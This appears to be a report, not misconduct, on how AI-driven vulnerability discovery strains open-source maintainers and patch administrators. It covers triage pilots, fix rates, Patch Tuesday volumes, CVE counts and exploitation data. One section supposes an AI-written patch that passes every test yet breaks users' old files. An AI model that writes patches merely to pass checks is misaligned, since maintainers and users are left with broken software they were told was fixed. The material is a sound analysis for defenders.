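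Mosk's other checks make it less likely that the additional flaws were useless to attackers. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a vulnerability in the next 30 days, gave the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities about the same scores after the launch as before. The number of these firms' vulnerabilities with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large firms outside China, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers thus had more to work with but did not visibly exploit more flaws. Like defenders, they may have limited time and choose the flaws that gain them the most.

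Google's figures for all software suggest that attackers have become more active. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers used between January and August 2026 (about 18 a month), compared with 127 in all of 2025 (about 11 a month). Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, but the researchers attribute most of the growth to attacks on flaws that were already public. They think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements.

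These counts are consistent with Mosk's results, which cover 13 firms and measure changes relative to similar companies. If attacks increased equally on all companies, his comparison would show no effect. It also includes only vulnerabilities published up to May, before the Glasswing firms' disclosures reached their summer levels.

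## The GitHub and Microsoft pilot: checking findings before maintainers see them

Large companies can have their own security staff sort an AI scanner's findings before programmers see them, but most open-source projects have nobody to do this. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which hosts the code of many such projects, did the sorting for six of them in a pilot they announced on 17 November 2026. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports, which the maintainers received privately.

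### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

The pilot covered AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, which include a web server, an image converter and tools for building AI agents. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the process. Microsoft's security models scanned the code, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked findings by hand to confirm that the flaws were real, and worked out how to fix them. Nobody contacted the maintainers until these steps were finished.

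The news report doesn't say how many findings each step removed. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the whole process removed at least 95% of them. The researchers spent about two days on each project. With more than 330 findings per project, one person would have had less than three minutes per finding, or about 20 minutes if all seven researchers divided the work. So software probably discarded most of the findings before a person looked at them, or the researchers examined only a selection.

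Two days on each of six projects is 12 working days if one researcher worked on each, or about an hour per report sent. If all seven researchers worked on every project for two days, it was nearly seven hours per report. One of ImageMagick's maintainers said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on the fix. At that rate, the six projects' maintainers would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read 2,000 raw findings, but at most 99 hours to read the 99 reports.

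Each report came with a proposed fix, ranging from advice to a finished patch. By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached users in a release. The other 44 reports may be waiting, or the maintainers may have rejected some of them, so we know only that they accepted at least 55 as valid. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, and that repairs depended entirely on the maintainers' limited time.

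The six projects may not be typical. All had received support from a GitHub fund that, according to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025), pays maintainers to take part in a three-week programme. Their maintainers already knew GitHub and had recently worked on security, so those of other projects might respond more slowly. Microsoft announced a new version of its security model along with the results, so it had a reason to present them favourably.

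### Fix rates by channel

The pilot's 56% is high for reports that outsiders send to open-source projects. Lbath and colleagues compared earlier programmes by how the reports reach the people who own the code:

| How reports arrive | Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the owner's normal workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Selected and prepared individually | Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
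| Selected and prepared individually | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| Selected and prepared individually | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| In bulk | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| In bulk | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, reviewed by outside firms | 1,871 | 25% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| In bulk | XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |

(The split of Anthropic's reports differs by nine from the one on the company's dashboard.)

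syzbot is an automatic fuzzing service for the Linux kernel, and its figure covers reports from 2019 to 2023, before AI scanners were in use. Kernel developers fixed only about a quarter of them within 90 days. AI therefore didn't cause the low fix rate for bulk reports, but it has greatly increased the number of reports that people can send this way.

OSS-Fuzz also predates the AI scanners, and it sent nearly three times as many reports as syzbot. Projects fixed 71% of its reports in the same 90 days. Some projects can evidently handle a large number of machine-made reports, at least when they have signed up for the service and receive its reports as part of their normal work. Part of the difference may be that the kernel is a harder target than many of the libraries in OSS-Fuzz.

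Companies that scan their own code, such as Mozilla, seldom publish how many findings they started with, so there is no comparable percentage for them. The large increase in their fixes doesn't show how many known flaws remain.

Human review alone doesn't seem to be enough to get reports fixed. Anthropic's reviewed reports had five times the fix rate of its unreviewed ones, partly because the firms review the most serious findings first. But that rate was still no higher than syzbot's. Project Zero and Big Sleep, with fix rates above 90%, sent far fewer reports, so each one had less competition for the maintainers' time.

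### Infer: the same analyser with two fix rates

Facebook had a similar problem with internal bug reports. Its static analyser, *Infer*, originally ran every night on all of the Android app's code and produced a list of issues. The Infer team read the list and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false.

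The team then had Infer check each code change when a developer submitted it for review. The tool usually finished within 15 to 20 minutes and posted its findings as comments next to the new code. Developers now fixed over 70% of the reported issues. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, published in 2019, the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed.

The developers were less surprised than the Infer team. They explained that a report about other code forces a programmer to put aside the current problem, recall how that code works, and later return to what they were doing. During a review, they already have the relevant code in mind. A report about old code may also reach the wrong person, since whoever wrote the code may have left. Important reports are easy to miss in a long list. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) mentions that a single engineer can easily have hundreds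 of tasks waiting.

The comparison is imperfect because the nightly list covered the whole app, while the comments normally covered only mistakes the new change would introduce. A developer may well care more about a mistake in today's work than one that has been in the app for years without complaints. The near-zero rate also comes from only 20 to 30 issues. Still, the difference is too large to be chance, and it shows that accurate findings can be almost useless if they arrive at the wrong time.

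Open-source maintainers can use this method for new code, as Mozilla plans to do by scanning every change to Firefox. It doesn't help with old flaws in code that nobody is changing, such as FFmpeg's decoder for a 1990s video format. For old code, a better model is how Facebook used its security analyser, Zoncolan. Facebook's security experts searched and filtered the tool's findings, and gave a product engineer a task only if the issue was important enough. More than 80% of Zoncolan's reports led to some action. Microsoft's researchers did much the same job for the six projects in the pilot.

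### Patches from AI systems

A good patch saves the maintainer from having to write one. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%, according to DARPA. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 77% and 61% for the final because it counts 70 planted flaws. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

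The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. That was a serious limitation, because curl, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel are written mainly in C.

AI systems have improved since then. Kernel maintainers have accepted all the patches submitted from PortGPT, an AI agent that adapts existing fixes to older versions of Linux. On a test with real CVEs, the downloadable model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80% of the flaws, almost as many as two of OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its Defense Factory, a service that repairs code for selected partners, had to undo only 0.53% of its fixes. Lbath and colleagues, who collected these results, still consider patching less well measured than finding flaws. OpenAI's 0.53% figure is self-reported and excludes fixes that leave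 part of a vulnerability in place without causing visible trouble.

The pilot used Microsoft's Codename MDASH. Several members of Team Atlanta, which won the DARPA contest, later joined the team behind the system, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). In the pilot, human researchers still worked out the fixes.

### Passing the tests and taking responsibility

A patch can stop the crash, pass every test and still be wrong. For Minithumb, an AI system might write a patch that rejects every picture file containing fewer colours than its stated number. The damaged file no longer causes a crash, and every picture in the test collection still opens, so the patch passes.

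But suppose a popular drawing program from the 1990s always wrote 256 as the number of colours, even in files with fewer. Those pictures displayed correctly as long as they used only the colours in the file. After the update, thousands of people can't open their old drawings. A maintainer who remembered the program would instead have filled the missing colours with black, which prevents the crash and still lets the old drawings open.

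Whoever merges a patch has to deal with the complaints and understand the code well enough to change it again in five years, when the finder has usually moved on. Maintainers therefore have good reason to review a patch closely even if it passes the tests. They may also prefer to write their own, as FFmpeg's maintainers did for the flaw in its old video decoder. curl's maintainers found a few of Anthropic's patches almost exactly right but wrote more of the fixes themselves.

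Patch the Planet offers the best figures on how often maintainers accept such patches. In this programme, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to search open-source projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* promises that engineers review the findings before maintainers see them and help to develop patches. In early November 2026, Trail of Bits listed 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases:

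| Status | Issues |
|---|---|
| No patch yet | 1,376 |
| Patch waiting for the maintainers | 207 |
| Patch merged | 472 |

Maintainers had merged 70% of the 679 patches, but only 23% of all the issues had a merged fix, mainly because nobody had written a patch for most of the others. Some of these may not need one, because the total includes reports closed during triage. The list has no category for rejected patches, so it doesn't show how many there were. The engineers may also have started with the issues that were easiest to fix or most important to the maintainers.

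One maintainer wrote that the patches "only needed minor tweaks", and that other AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but misunderstand the project's security model. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, but it still seems plausible that the human engineers helped, since each spends a full week on a project and some begin by asking the maintainers what they need.

A rough calculation shows how much a 70% acceptance rate could help. Take the earlier team, which has 40 hours a week for ten reports that need five hours each. Suppose that two of the five hours go into writing the fix. A usable patch reduces the work to three hours, while an unusable one adds an hour of wasted review and raises it to six. If 70% are usable, the average is:

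0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.9 hours

The team then has just enough time to handle all ten reports. If only a third of the patches are usable, the average is five hours again, and the patches save no time.

The calculation assumes that reviewing a patch takes no longer than reviewing one's own work, which may be optimistic. In *Security Learnings from the Open Source Front Line*, Olson (2026) gives figures for Valkey, a database she helps maintain. During its last six-month release cycle, the number of commits (individual code changes) rose by 55%, while the volume of incoming code rose by 500%. The average commit was therefore almost four times as long as before. These figures cover all contributions, not just security patches, but the same people have to review both.

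### What gets lost or delayed

Every filter removes some real flaws along with the false ones. The Infer team warned that a tool that withholds uncertain findings will miss bugs, and Facebook accepted more false alarms from its security tools for that reason. If Microsoft's scan produced 3,000 findings, and 1% of the 2,901 discarded ones were real vulnerabilities that no other report covered, then the 99 reports that maintainers received left out about 29 vulnerabilities.

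The people filtering the findings may also judge them less accurately than the maintainers would. An outside researcher might dismiss a crash as harmless without knowing that thousands of websites run the code on files from strangers. Microsoft could estimate how many real vulnerabilities are wrongly discarded by having its researchers, or preferably the maintainers, examine a random sample of the discarded findings.

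Checking findings first delays reports of real flaws to maintainers. This delay matters more now that several people often find the same flaw within weeks, as happened with PHP. The checking can also become a bottleneck if too few people do it, as it did at Anthropic.

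## Microsoft's October 2026 updates: the load on those who install patches

On 13 October 2026, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 vulnerabilities. Its previous record for a full year was 1,261, in 2020, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Its own engineers wrote the fixes, so the flaws created no work for volunteer maintainers. But a fix protects a computer only after someone installs it, and at most companies, hospitals and government offices, a few administrators do this.

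Microsoft publishes most of its fixes once a month, on what administrators call Patch Tuesday. October's release was the largest so far, but the releases before and after it were also large. September's had 974 fixes, and myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) puts November's at roughly 1,093.

### Almost no minor flaws, and one under attack

Published counts of the October flaws differ by two or three. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) lists 1,414. Microsoft rated all but seven of these either critical (78) or important (1,329), the two highest of its four severity levels. Critical roughly means that an attacker needs little or no help from the victim. For example, one flaw in Outlook lets an attacker run code on a computer as soon as Outlook shows a malicious email in its preview pane.

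On these ratings, hardly any of the flaws were minor. But the list leaves out flaws that Microsoft found and decided not to fix in a security update, so it can't show how many trivial findings the company's scanners produced. *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), which Microsoft published in May, says the company was not changing its threshold for issuing such fixes for the time being.

Attackers were already using one of the flaws, which lets a specially made file get past Windows' usual warnings. The victim has to open the file, so Microsoft probably rated the flaw important rather than critical. If so, an administrator who read only the 78 critical entries would have missed the one flaw attackers were using.

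### Hundreds of fixes in one update

Windows accounted for 1,102 of the October flaws, but nobody had to install 1,102 patches. Each supported version of Windows gets one cumulative update a month, which contains the new fixes for that version together with all the earlier ones. Two sets of release notes, Microsoft's *July 2026 Security Updates* (2026) and Microsoft's *September 2026 Security Updates* (2026), show how little the number of updates depends on the number of flaws:

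| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows vulnerabilities | 416 | 723 |
| Windows updates, one per version | 35 | 32 |
| Office 2016 vulnerabilities | 82 | 111 |
| Office 2016 updates | 18 | 18 |

The number of Windows flaws rose by 74%, while the number of updates fell slightly. A company whose computers all run the same version of Windows had one Windows update to install in each month.

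Minor flaws therefore make much less work for an administrator than for a maintainer. In the example of the team with time for eight reports a week, every extra report took five hours. Here an extra fix comes with an update that the administrator would install anyway. But to stop the attack on the Windows warnings, a company has to accept every other change in the same update, because it can't install the urgent fix alone.

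Reading about the flaws is different, because that work grows with their number. Suppose a security team spends five minutes on each entry. Microsoft fixed just over 1,100 flaws in 2025, or about 92 a month, so the team would have needed about eight hours a month. October's 1,413 entries would take 118 hours, or nearly three working weeks, so the team would finish shortly before the next release.

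### Where the work of installing grows

Companies also have to update software other than Windows. *Microsoft just broke its October Patch Tuesday record again* (Huculak, 2026) lists 134 October flaws in Office, 61 in developer tools and 36 in SharePoint Server, and each of these products has its own updates. Other software makers release updates too, and Adobe's October advisories covered another 176 flaws. If AI scanning increases a product's security updates from two a year to one a month, its administrators have six times as many to install, however few flaws each one fixes.

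Many companies test updates before they install them everywhere, because a fix can break a program they rely on. Microsoft's *July 14, 2026—KB5101649 (OS Build 28000.2525)* (2026) warns that one security change might stop some applications from working if they use unregistered network components from other companies. The more changes an update contains, the more likely it is to include one like that. If each fix had a 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking something a company needs, an update with 100 fixes would cause trouble about 5% of the time. With 1,102 fixes the figure would be 42%:

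1 − (1,999 ÷ 2,000)^1,102 ≈ 0.42

The 1 in 2,000 figure is invented, and no version of Windows has all 1,102 flaws, but the risk clearly rises with the number of changes even when the number of updates stays the same.

Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) describes two features that partly help with this. Customers can try a preview of each month's update two weeks early, and they can undo a single faulty change without removing the whole update. But the preview contains only non-security changes, so customers can't use it to test the security fixes, which are the part that has grown. Undoing a faulty security fix also brings back the flaw it fixed.

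Some machines can't restart whenever an update arrives. A hospital can't switch off a patient monitor during an operation, and a factory may stop its production line only a few times a year. Microsoft can now update many Windows 11 computers and servers without a restart, but they still need one every few months. This method also doesn't help when a machine's manufacturer must approve every change to its software.

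Unlike the many Windows flaws that one cumulative update fixes, a single flaw in a library used by other programs can require many separate updates. If a design studio uses six programs that contain Minithumb, a flaw in that library means six updates from six companies, arriving on different days. The studio may not know that the programs contain Minithumb. A low-severity flaw in a popular library can therefore cause more work worldwide than several hundred flaws in Windows.

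The people who install patches show signs of strain. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of a sample of company devices had installed an update two weeks after its release. Muncaster's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) cites a survey by the security firm Socura in which 22% of British security chiefs had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid Patch Tuesday. Neither figure comes with an earlier one for comparison, so they don't show how much of the strain is due to AI.

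### Fixes that never reach older versions

An administrator can install every available update and still run software with a flaw that its maintainers have already fixed. Most projects write new code in a main version and maintain older versions for users who don't want to upgrade. A fix in the main version helps those users only if someone also copies it into the older versions, which programmers call backporting.

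Suppose Minithumb's volunteers are working on version 3, while most photo programs still use version 2. They add the missing check to version 3 and close the report, but forget to fix version 2. No patch is then available for the photo programs, and anyone can read the repaired code in version 3.

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, searched open-source projects for such cases. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he said he had found thousands, including serious flaws in well-known projects. Orca has an interest in the problem looking large, and a count from automated searches probably includes some mistakes, but his explanation is plausible. Maintainers usually know that they are fixing a vulnerability, and the change often names the security advisory. They leave the older version unfixed because copying the fix is manual work, only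 they know which versions they still support, and small projects would rather spend the time on features. Some projects have a label that should start the copying automatically, but the maintainers never use it or it doesn't work.

AI agents such as PortGPT can help with the copying, but the maintainers still have to test each old version and release it.

### From unknown to known and unrepaired

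Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that unrepaired flaws were usually ones nobody had found, but that because of AI scanning, they are now usually ones that someone has found, confirmed, rated and listed, but that remain unfixed when the product ships. Users are as exposed as before, but the company now knows about the flaw and they don't.

Sistany wants companies to measure this with a simple fraction at each release:

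coverage = vulnerabilities repaired ÷ vulnerabilities identified

If a company confirms 100 flaws in a product and repairs 60 before release, its coverage is 60%. He calls the other 40 the residue. Only confirmed flaws count, without duplicates, and a workaround that leaves the flaw in place doesn't count as a repair. A company could still raise its coverage by looking for fewer flaws, so he wants it to publish what it scanned and how.

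Sistany doesn't think the 40 are a random sample, because teams tend to do the easy repairs first. The ones left are hard because they involve the software's design, such as two services that trust each other when they shouldn't. A mistake like that may be very useful to an attacker. Sistany concedes that some flaws don't fit this pattern, since a memory error in code that reads strangers' files, like the one in FFmpeg's decoder, is usually easy to repair and also very useful to an attacker. He also warns that attackers have reason to steal the list of unrepaired flaws, because it saves them the work of finding and confirming the flaws themselves.

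No public figures show how many known flaws companies ship with. Sistany therefore turns to the next stage, where organisations install published fixes, and uses Verizon's annual report on data breaches. It covers flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used:

| Flaws known to be exploited | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully repaired | 38% | 26% |
| Left entirely untouched | 12% | 16% |
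| Median time to full repair | 32 days | 43 days |

Qualys, which supplied data for that report, found that 60 to 70% of these flaws were still open after seven days, in both well-run and badly run organisations. The number of cases had grown by 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, counting a flaw once for each machine it affects. The median time to close a case stayed at nine days, but teams closed a smaller share of cases. If the repair percentages applied to these cases, teams would have repaired about 137 million in 2025, up from 112 million, but would still have fallen further behind.

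These are the flaws with the strongest case for quick action, so the figures are a bad sign for the rest. But they describe 2025, before Mythos and before Microsoft's releases passed 1,000 flaws, so AI scanners can't have caused much of the decline. The figures show that many organisations were already behind when the extra flaws began to arrive. They also provide little evidence about Sistany's main subject, the flaws that companies knowingly ship. Microsoft hasn't published how many flaws it had confirmed by its October release, so that release could reflect either excellent or poor coverage.

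Sistany expects that making patches easier to write won't close the gap, because the steps that take the most effort are testing, backporting, scheduling releases and getting customers to upgrade. He says he would be wrong if writing the patch turned out to be most of the effort, and he knows of no published breakdown that would settle the question. Patch the Planet's figures are some evidence against him, since two thirds of the issues its engineers reported had no patch. He may still be right about large companies, which have programmers to write patches and customers who are slow to install them.

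Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are using, but not those that only the manufacturer knows about. As his other test, Sistany predicts that companies would look for fewer flaws if a law made them act on every one they found and there was no independent record of their findings. He would be wrong if such a law came in and companies kept finding as many as before.

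### How attackers learn from fixes

Comparing a program before and after a security fix shows what changed, which often reveals the flaw. For example, a reader of Minithumb's one-line fix can guess that a file with the wrong number of colours will crash the old version. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, but researchers and attackers can compare the program files from before and after an update. This used to take skill and patience. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working attacks, so projects have to release their fixes faster. The test in which GLM 5.3 attacked Firefox using the browser's public fixes supports his argument.

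Each published fix therefore helps people who install it quickly and slightly endangers people who don't. If nobody would have found a minor flaw for another ten years, a company that takes six months to update was safer before the fix came out. If attackers were about to find the flaw with their own tools, publishing the fix adds little to the company's risk.

Attackers seem to have been more active in 2026, but not faster. For flaws that attackers use soon after publication, the median delay is still two to five days in the figures from Lbath and colleagues. That was already too fast for organisations that need more than two weeks to update half their machines.

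Organisations that can't install fixes within days can still make attacks harder. In its May note, Microsoft recommends requiring a second login factor, exposing fewer machines to the internet, and dividing networks into separate parts. Dividing a network makes it harder for an intruder in one part to reach the others, even if they still have minor unpatched flaws. These measures also work against flaws nobody has found yet, so an organisation without them would probably gain more from adding them than from installing a few hundred more minor fixes a week sooner.

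### What administrators install first

Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra advises teams to start with the Microsoft flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. CISA had added only 26 of these in 2026 by mid-October. Satnam Narang of Tenable, another security company, told CyberScoop in September that AI was "creating larger haystacks, but it isn’t finding more needles". On Windows, a team that follows Reguly's advice installs the cumulative update, which includes the other fixes, so the team is mostly choosing which machines and products to patch first.

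Microsoft tells customers to decide by "exposure and impact, not raw count". Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, recommend weighing how likely an attack is, whether attackers can reach the machine, and how far they could get from there. Hinnant (2026), in *Building a risk-based patching response for Windows Server*, applies the same idea to servers, with the speed of patching set by the risk. A public web server might get an update the same night, while an archive server without an internet connection might wait for the next planned maintenance. All three are Microsoft publications, and the company sells tools for this kind of sorting, but customers can follow the advice without them.

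Microsoft is also trying out "risk cohorts" to cut down the reading. A team answers a few questions about its own systems, such as which of them open files from strangers or which services outsiders can reach, and applies each answer to a whole group of flaws instead of assessing over 1,000 entries separately. If 200 flaws can be exploited only with a malicious file and a server never opens files from outside, the team can move all 200 down its list for that server at once.

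The US government has made a similar method compulsory for its civilian agencies. In June 2026 CISA replaced its fixed deadlines with a directive that, as Sistany describes it, sorts flaws by whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. If all four answers point to high risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw. Agencies have longer to fix other flaws, and those in the lowest group can wait until the machine's next major upgrade, with no set date.

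Under the directive, agencies may knowingly leave minor flaws unrepaired. Sistany thinks CISA is right to allow this, because agencies would ignore an order to repair everything promptly. An agency also has to raise a flaw's priority again if it connects the affected machine to the internet or if CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue. But he objects that most of the questions are really about how likely outsiders are to find and use the flaw, and that CISA worked out the answers when finding flaws was expensive. A serious design mistake in an isolated system goes to the bottom of the list, and since the directive is public, attackers with a cheap scanner can work out where to look for it.

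## Few recorded flaws are attacked: what repairing the rest is worth

VulnCheck's count of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November and stood at 100,222 that afternoon, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German news report. Another public count, CVE.ICU, had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. By VulnCheck's count, attackers use about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, and that share has stayed steady.

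Because the total doubled, a steady share means attackers used more flaws. If the 1.4% applies to each year's new vulnerabilities, the number that attackers used rose from about 700 to about 1,400. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, found a 105% rise in published vulnerabilities in a year and a 37% rise in additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited ones. Google's researchers put the growth in exploitation at almost 100%, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. At the large firms with early access to Mythos, by contrast, the exploited share fell while the number of exploited flaws hardly changed.

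None of these counts shows that AI scanning caused the extra attacks, since attackers may have become more active for other reasons. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had used about 1% of the vulnerabilities that AI discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). That is a little below the general rate, but many of those flaws were only a few months old, so attackers had less time to use them.

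### How anyone learns that attackers used a flaw

Most evidence of exploitation comes from companies that investigate break-ins, software makers whose customers report attacks, and honeypots, which are decoy computers put online to attract attackers. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue once it has reliable evidence of an attack. VulnCheck keeps a longer catalogue, based partly on data from its own honeypots.

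The two catalogues can differ completely on the same software. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a free medical records system. More than 100 vulnerabilities in it became public in November 2026, many of them through VulnCheck, which also issues CVE numbers. VulnCheck set up vulnerable copies of OpenEMR in seven countries as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks arrived on 9 November, the day after VulnCheck published the first batch. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight vulnerabilities, six of them new. Some attackers stole database passwords and installed software that would let them return.

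CISA's catalogue contained none of the eight, so an administrator who relied on it would have concluded that attackers had no interest in OpenEMR. The six new flaws account for up to 6% of those published that month, about four times VulnCheck's general rate.

VulnCheck saw these attacks because it had put decoys there. Most of the 100,000 vulnerabilities have no decoys, so the true share that attackers use is probably higher than 1.4%. Decoys also record only attackers who come to them over the internet, so they miss somebody emailing a damaged picture to one photographer whose program contains Minithumb. Spies who use a flaw against a few chosen victims may go unnoticed for years. On the other hand, an attack on a decoy doesn't show that the same attack succeeded against a real clinic, and VulnCheck sells data from its decoys.

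The 1.4% is a rough guide to how rare attacks are, but the way vulnerabilities are counted makes it a poor basis for judging whether attacks became more or less common from one year to the next. The Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 57,883 published vulnerabilities and 674 catalogue listings for the first eight months of 2026, and its makers refuse to divide one by the other. More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published vulnerabilities without any change in the software. Catalogue listings are counted by the date a flaw was listed, which may be long after attackers began using it.

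### More severe flaws, older flaws and the time to attack

Most of the findings that curl received in November were trivial, but severity ratings across all published vulnerabilities have risen. Lbath and colleagues found that issuers rated 46% of new vulnerabilities high or critical in 2025 and 56% from July to October 2026. The share also rose within the same issuers and the same types of flaw, so a change in who reports to the list doesn't explain the increase.

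Part of the rise continues an older trend. When Lbath and colleagues kept the mix of issuers fixed, the share grew by four points a year, from 38% in 2023 to 46% in 2025, then by eleven points to 57% in the latest months. Entries that credit an AI system had about the same share of severe ratings as other entries from the same issuers. Scanners may be finding serious flaws that people had missed. Issuers may also be rating similar flaws as more severe, perhaps because some let a language model suggest the score, and models tend to overrate severity.

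Among flaws whose age is known, those at least ten years old and rated high or critical also appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of that increase comes from the larger total number of flaws, since the share of old flaws rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the Linux kernel, the age is known for only 2 to 3% of entries.

One example is an 18-year-old vulnerability in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware (the software that starts a server before its operating system loads). Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes how the company found the flaw with an internal model and helped repair it. The fix could take months to reach the machines that need it.

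Figures from the security company Rapid7 show that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). This speed is not new. Besides the steady median of two to five days, Lbath and colleagues found that CISA had listed 24 to 30% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of their CVE entry, with no trend since 2022. In 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the entry, up from one or two.

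The large acceleration in attacks came before AI systems were finding real vulnerabilities. The security firm Mandiant put the average time from a patch to the first known attack at 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and five days in 2023. For 2025 it estimated minus seven days, meaning that attacks began before the patch on average. The 2026 figures from Lbath and colleagues leave out the months with the most disclosures, because flaws published after mid-July had not had enough time to be attacked.

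### Choosing among 100,000 flaws

A company can't choose what to repair by severity alone. If issuers rate 56% of 100,000 flaws high or critical, a company that repairs all 56,000 would fix 40 severe flaws for each one that attackers use, even if all 1,400 exploited flaws were among them. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, gives much the same advice as Microsoft, to weigh exposure and impact as well. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, wants software makers to publish more about which bugs are much easier to exploit, because defenders learn little about their risk from knowing that an update has 1,000 fixes.

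Companies used to get much of this information from the National Vulnerability Database. Its staff at NIST, the US standards institute, added a severity score, the type of mistake and a machine-readable list of affected products to each CVE entry. A company's tools could then match the list against its computers. The staff fell behind in early 2024, a year with only about 40,000 entries. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. It now gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue, in software federal agencies use and in software the government considers critical. The database still lists the others, but often without the added details.

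This puts serious flaws first, as did the team that received ten reports a week and had time for eight, and that order helped them. It also leaves companies more dependent on whoever issued the CVE number. If Minithumb's volunteers don't list the affected versions correctly, NIST might not correct the entry, and a company's tools could then miss the flaw in its photo programs.

Defenders can also sort the list by exploit-prediction scores. The best known, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, comes from FIRST, the organisation behind CVSS. Its statistical model estimates how likely a vulnerability is to be attacked in the next 30 days by comparing it with earlier ones, using facts such as its type, the maker of the software and whether exploit code is public. The estimates are updated daily. If 1,000 flaws each score 0.5%, about five of them can be expected to be attacked within 30 days,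 but the scores don't identify which five.

A company could repair ten flaws that score 40% before those 1,000. It should expect four attacks on the ten, nearly as many as on the 1,000, for a hundredth of the repairs. But the model was trained on detected attacks, so gaps in the records affect its scores. It also has no information about a particular company's computers. A flaw that scores 0.5% deserves quick attention on a public server that holds medical records, and one that scores 40% can wait if the company has switched off the affected feature.

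### Would attackers have found the flaw anyway?

The fact that attackers rarely use a flaw doesn't show whether it is worth repairing, since it may be useless to them or they may not have found it. Finding and publishing a flaw creates work for maintainers and administrators, and the fix shows attackers where to look. In 2004, before AI tools, the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that finding and publishing a flaw makes users safer only if attackers would have found the same flaw themselves, or if the repair noticeably reduces the number of flaws left for them to find. Otherwise, the repair closes a hole that attackers didn't know about, and they use a different one.

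The first condition depends heavily on the chance of rediscovery. Lbath and colleagues attribute the estimate of 5.7% a year to a 2017 study by RAND, an American research institute, of zero-days that their finders had kept secret. Such a study can count only rediscoveries that became public, so attackers may have secretly found more of the flaws.

An invented example shows how much depends on this number. Suppose 1,000 companies use a program and a researcher finds a flaw in it. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is a 5.7% chance that an attacker finds the flaw within a year. All 1,000 companies would then be exposed, because there is no fix:

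0.057 × 1,000 = 57 companies exposed on average

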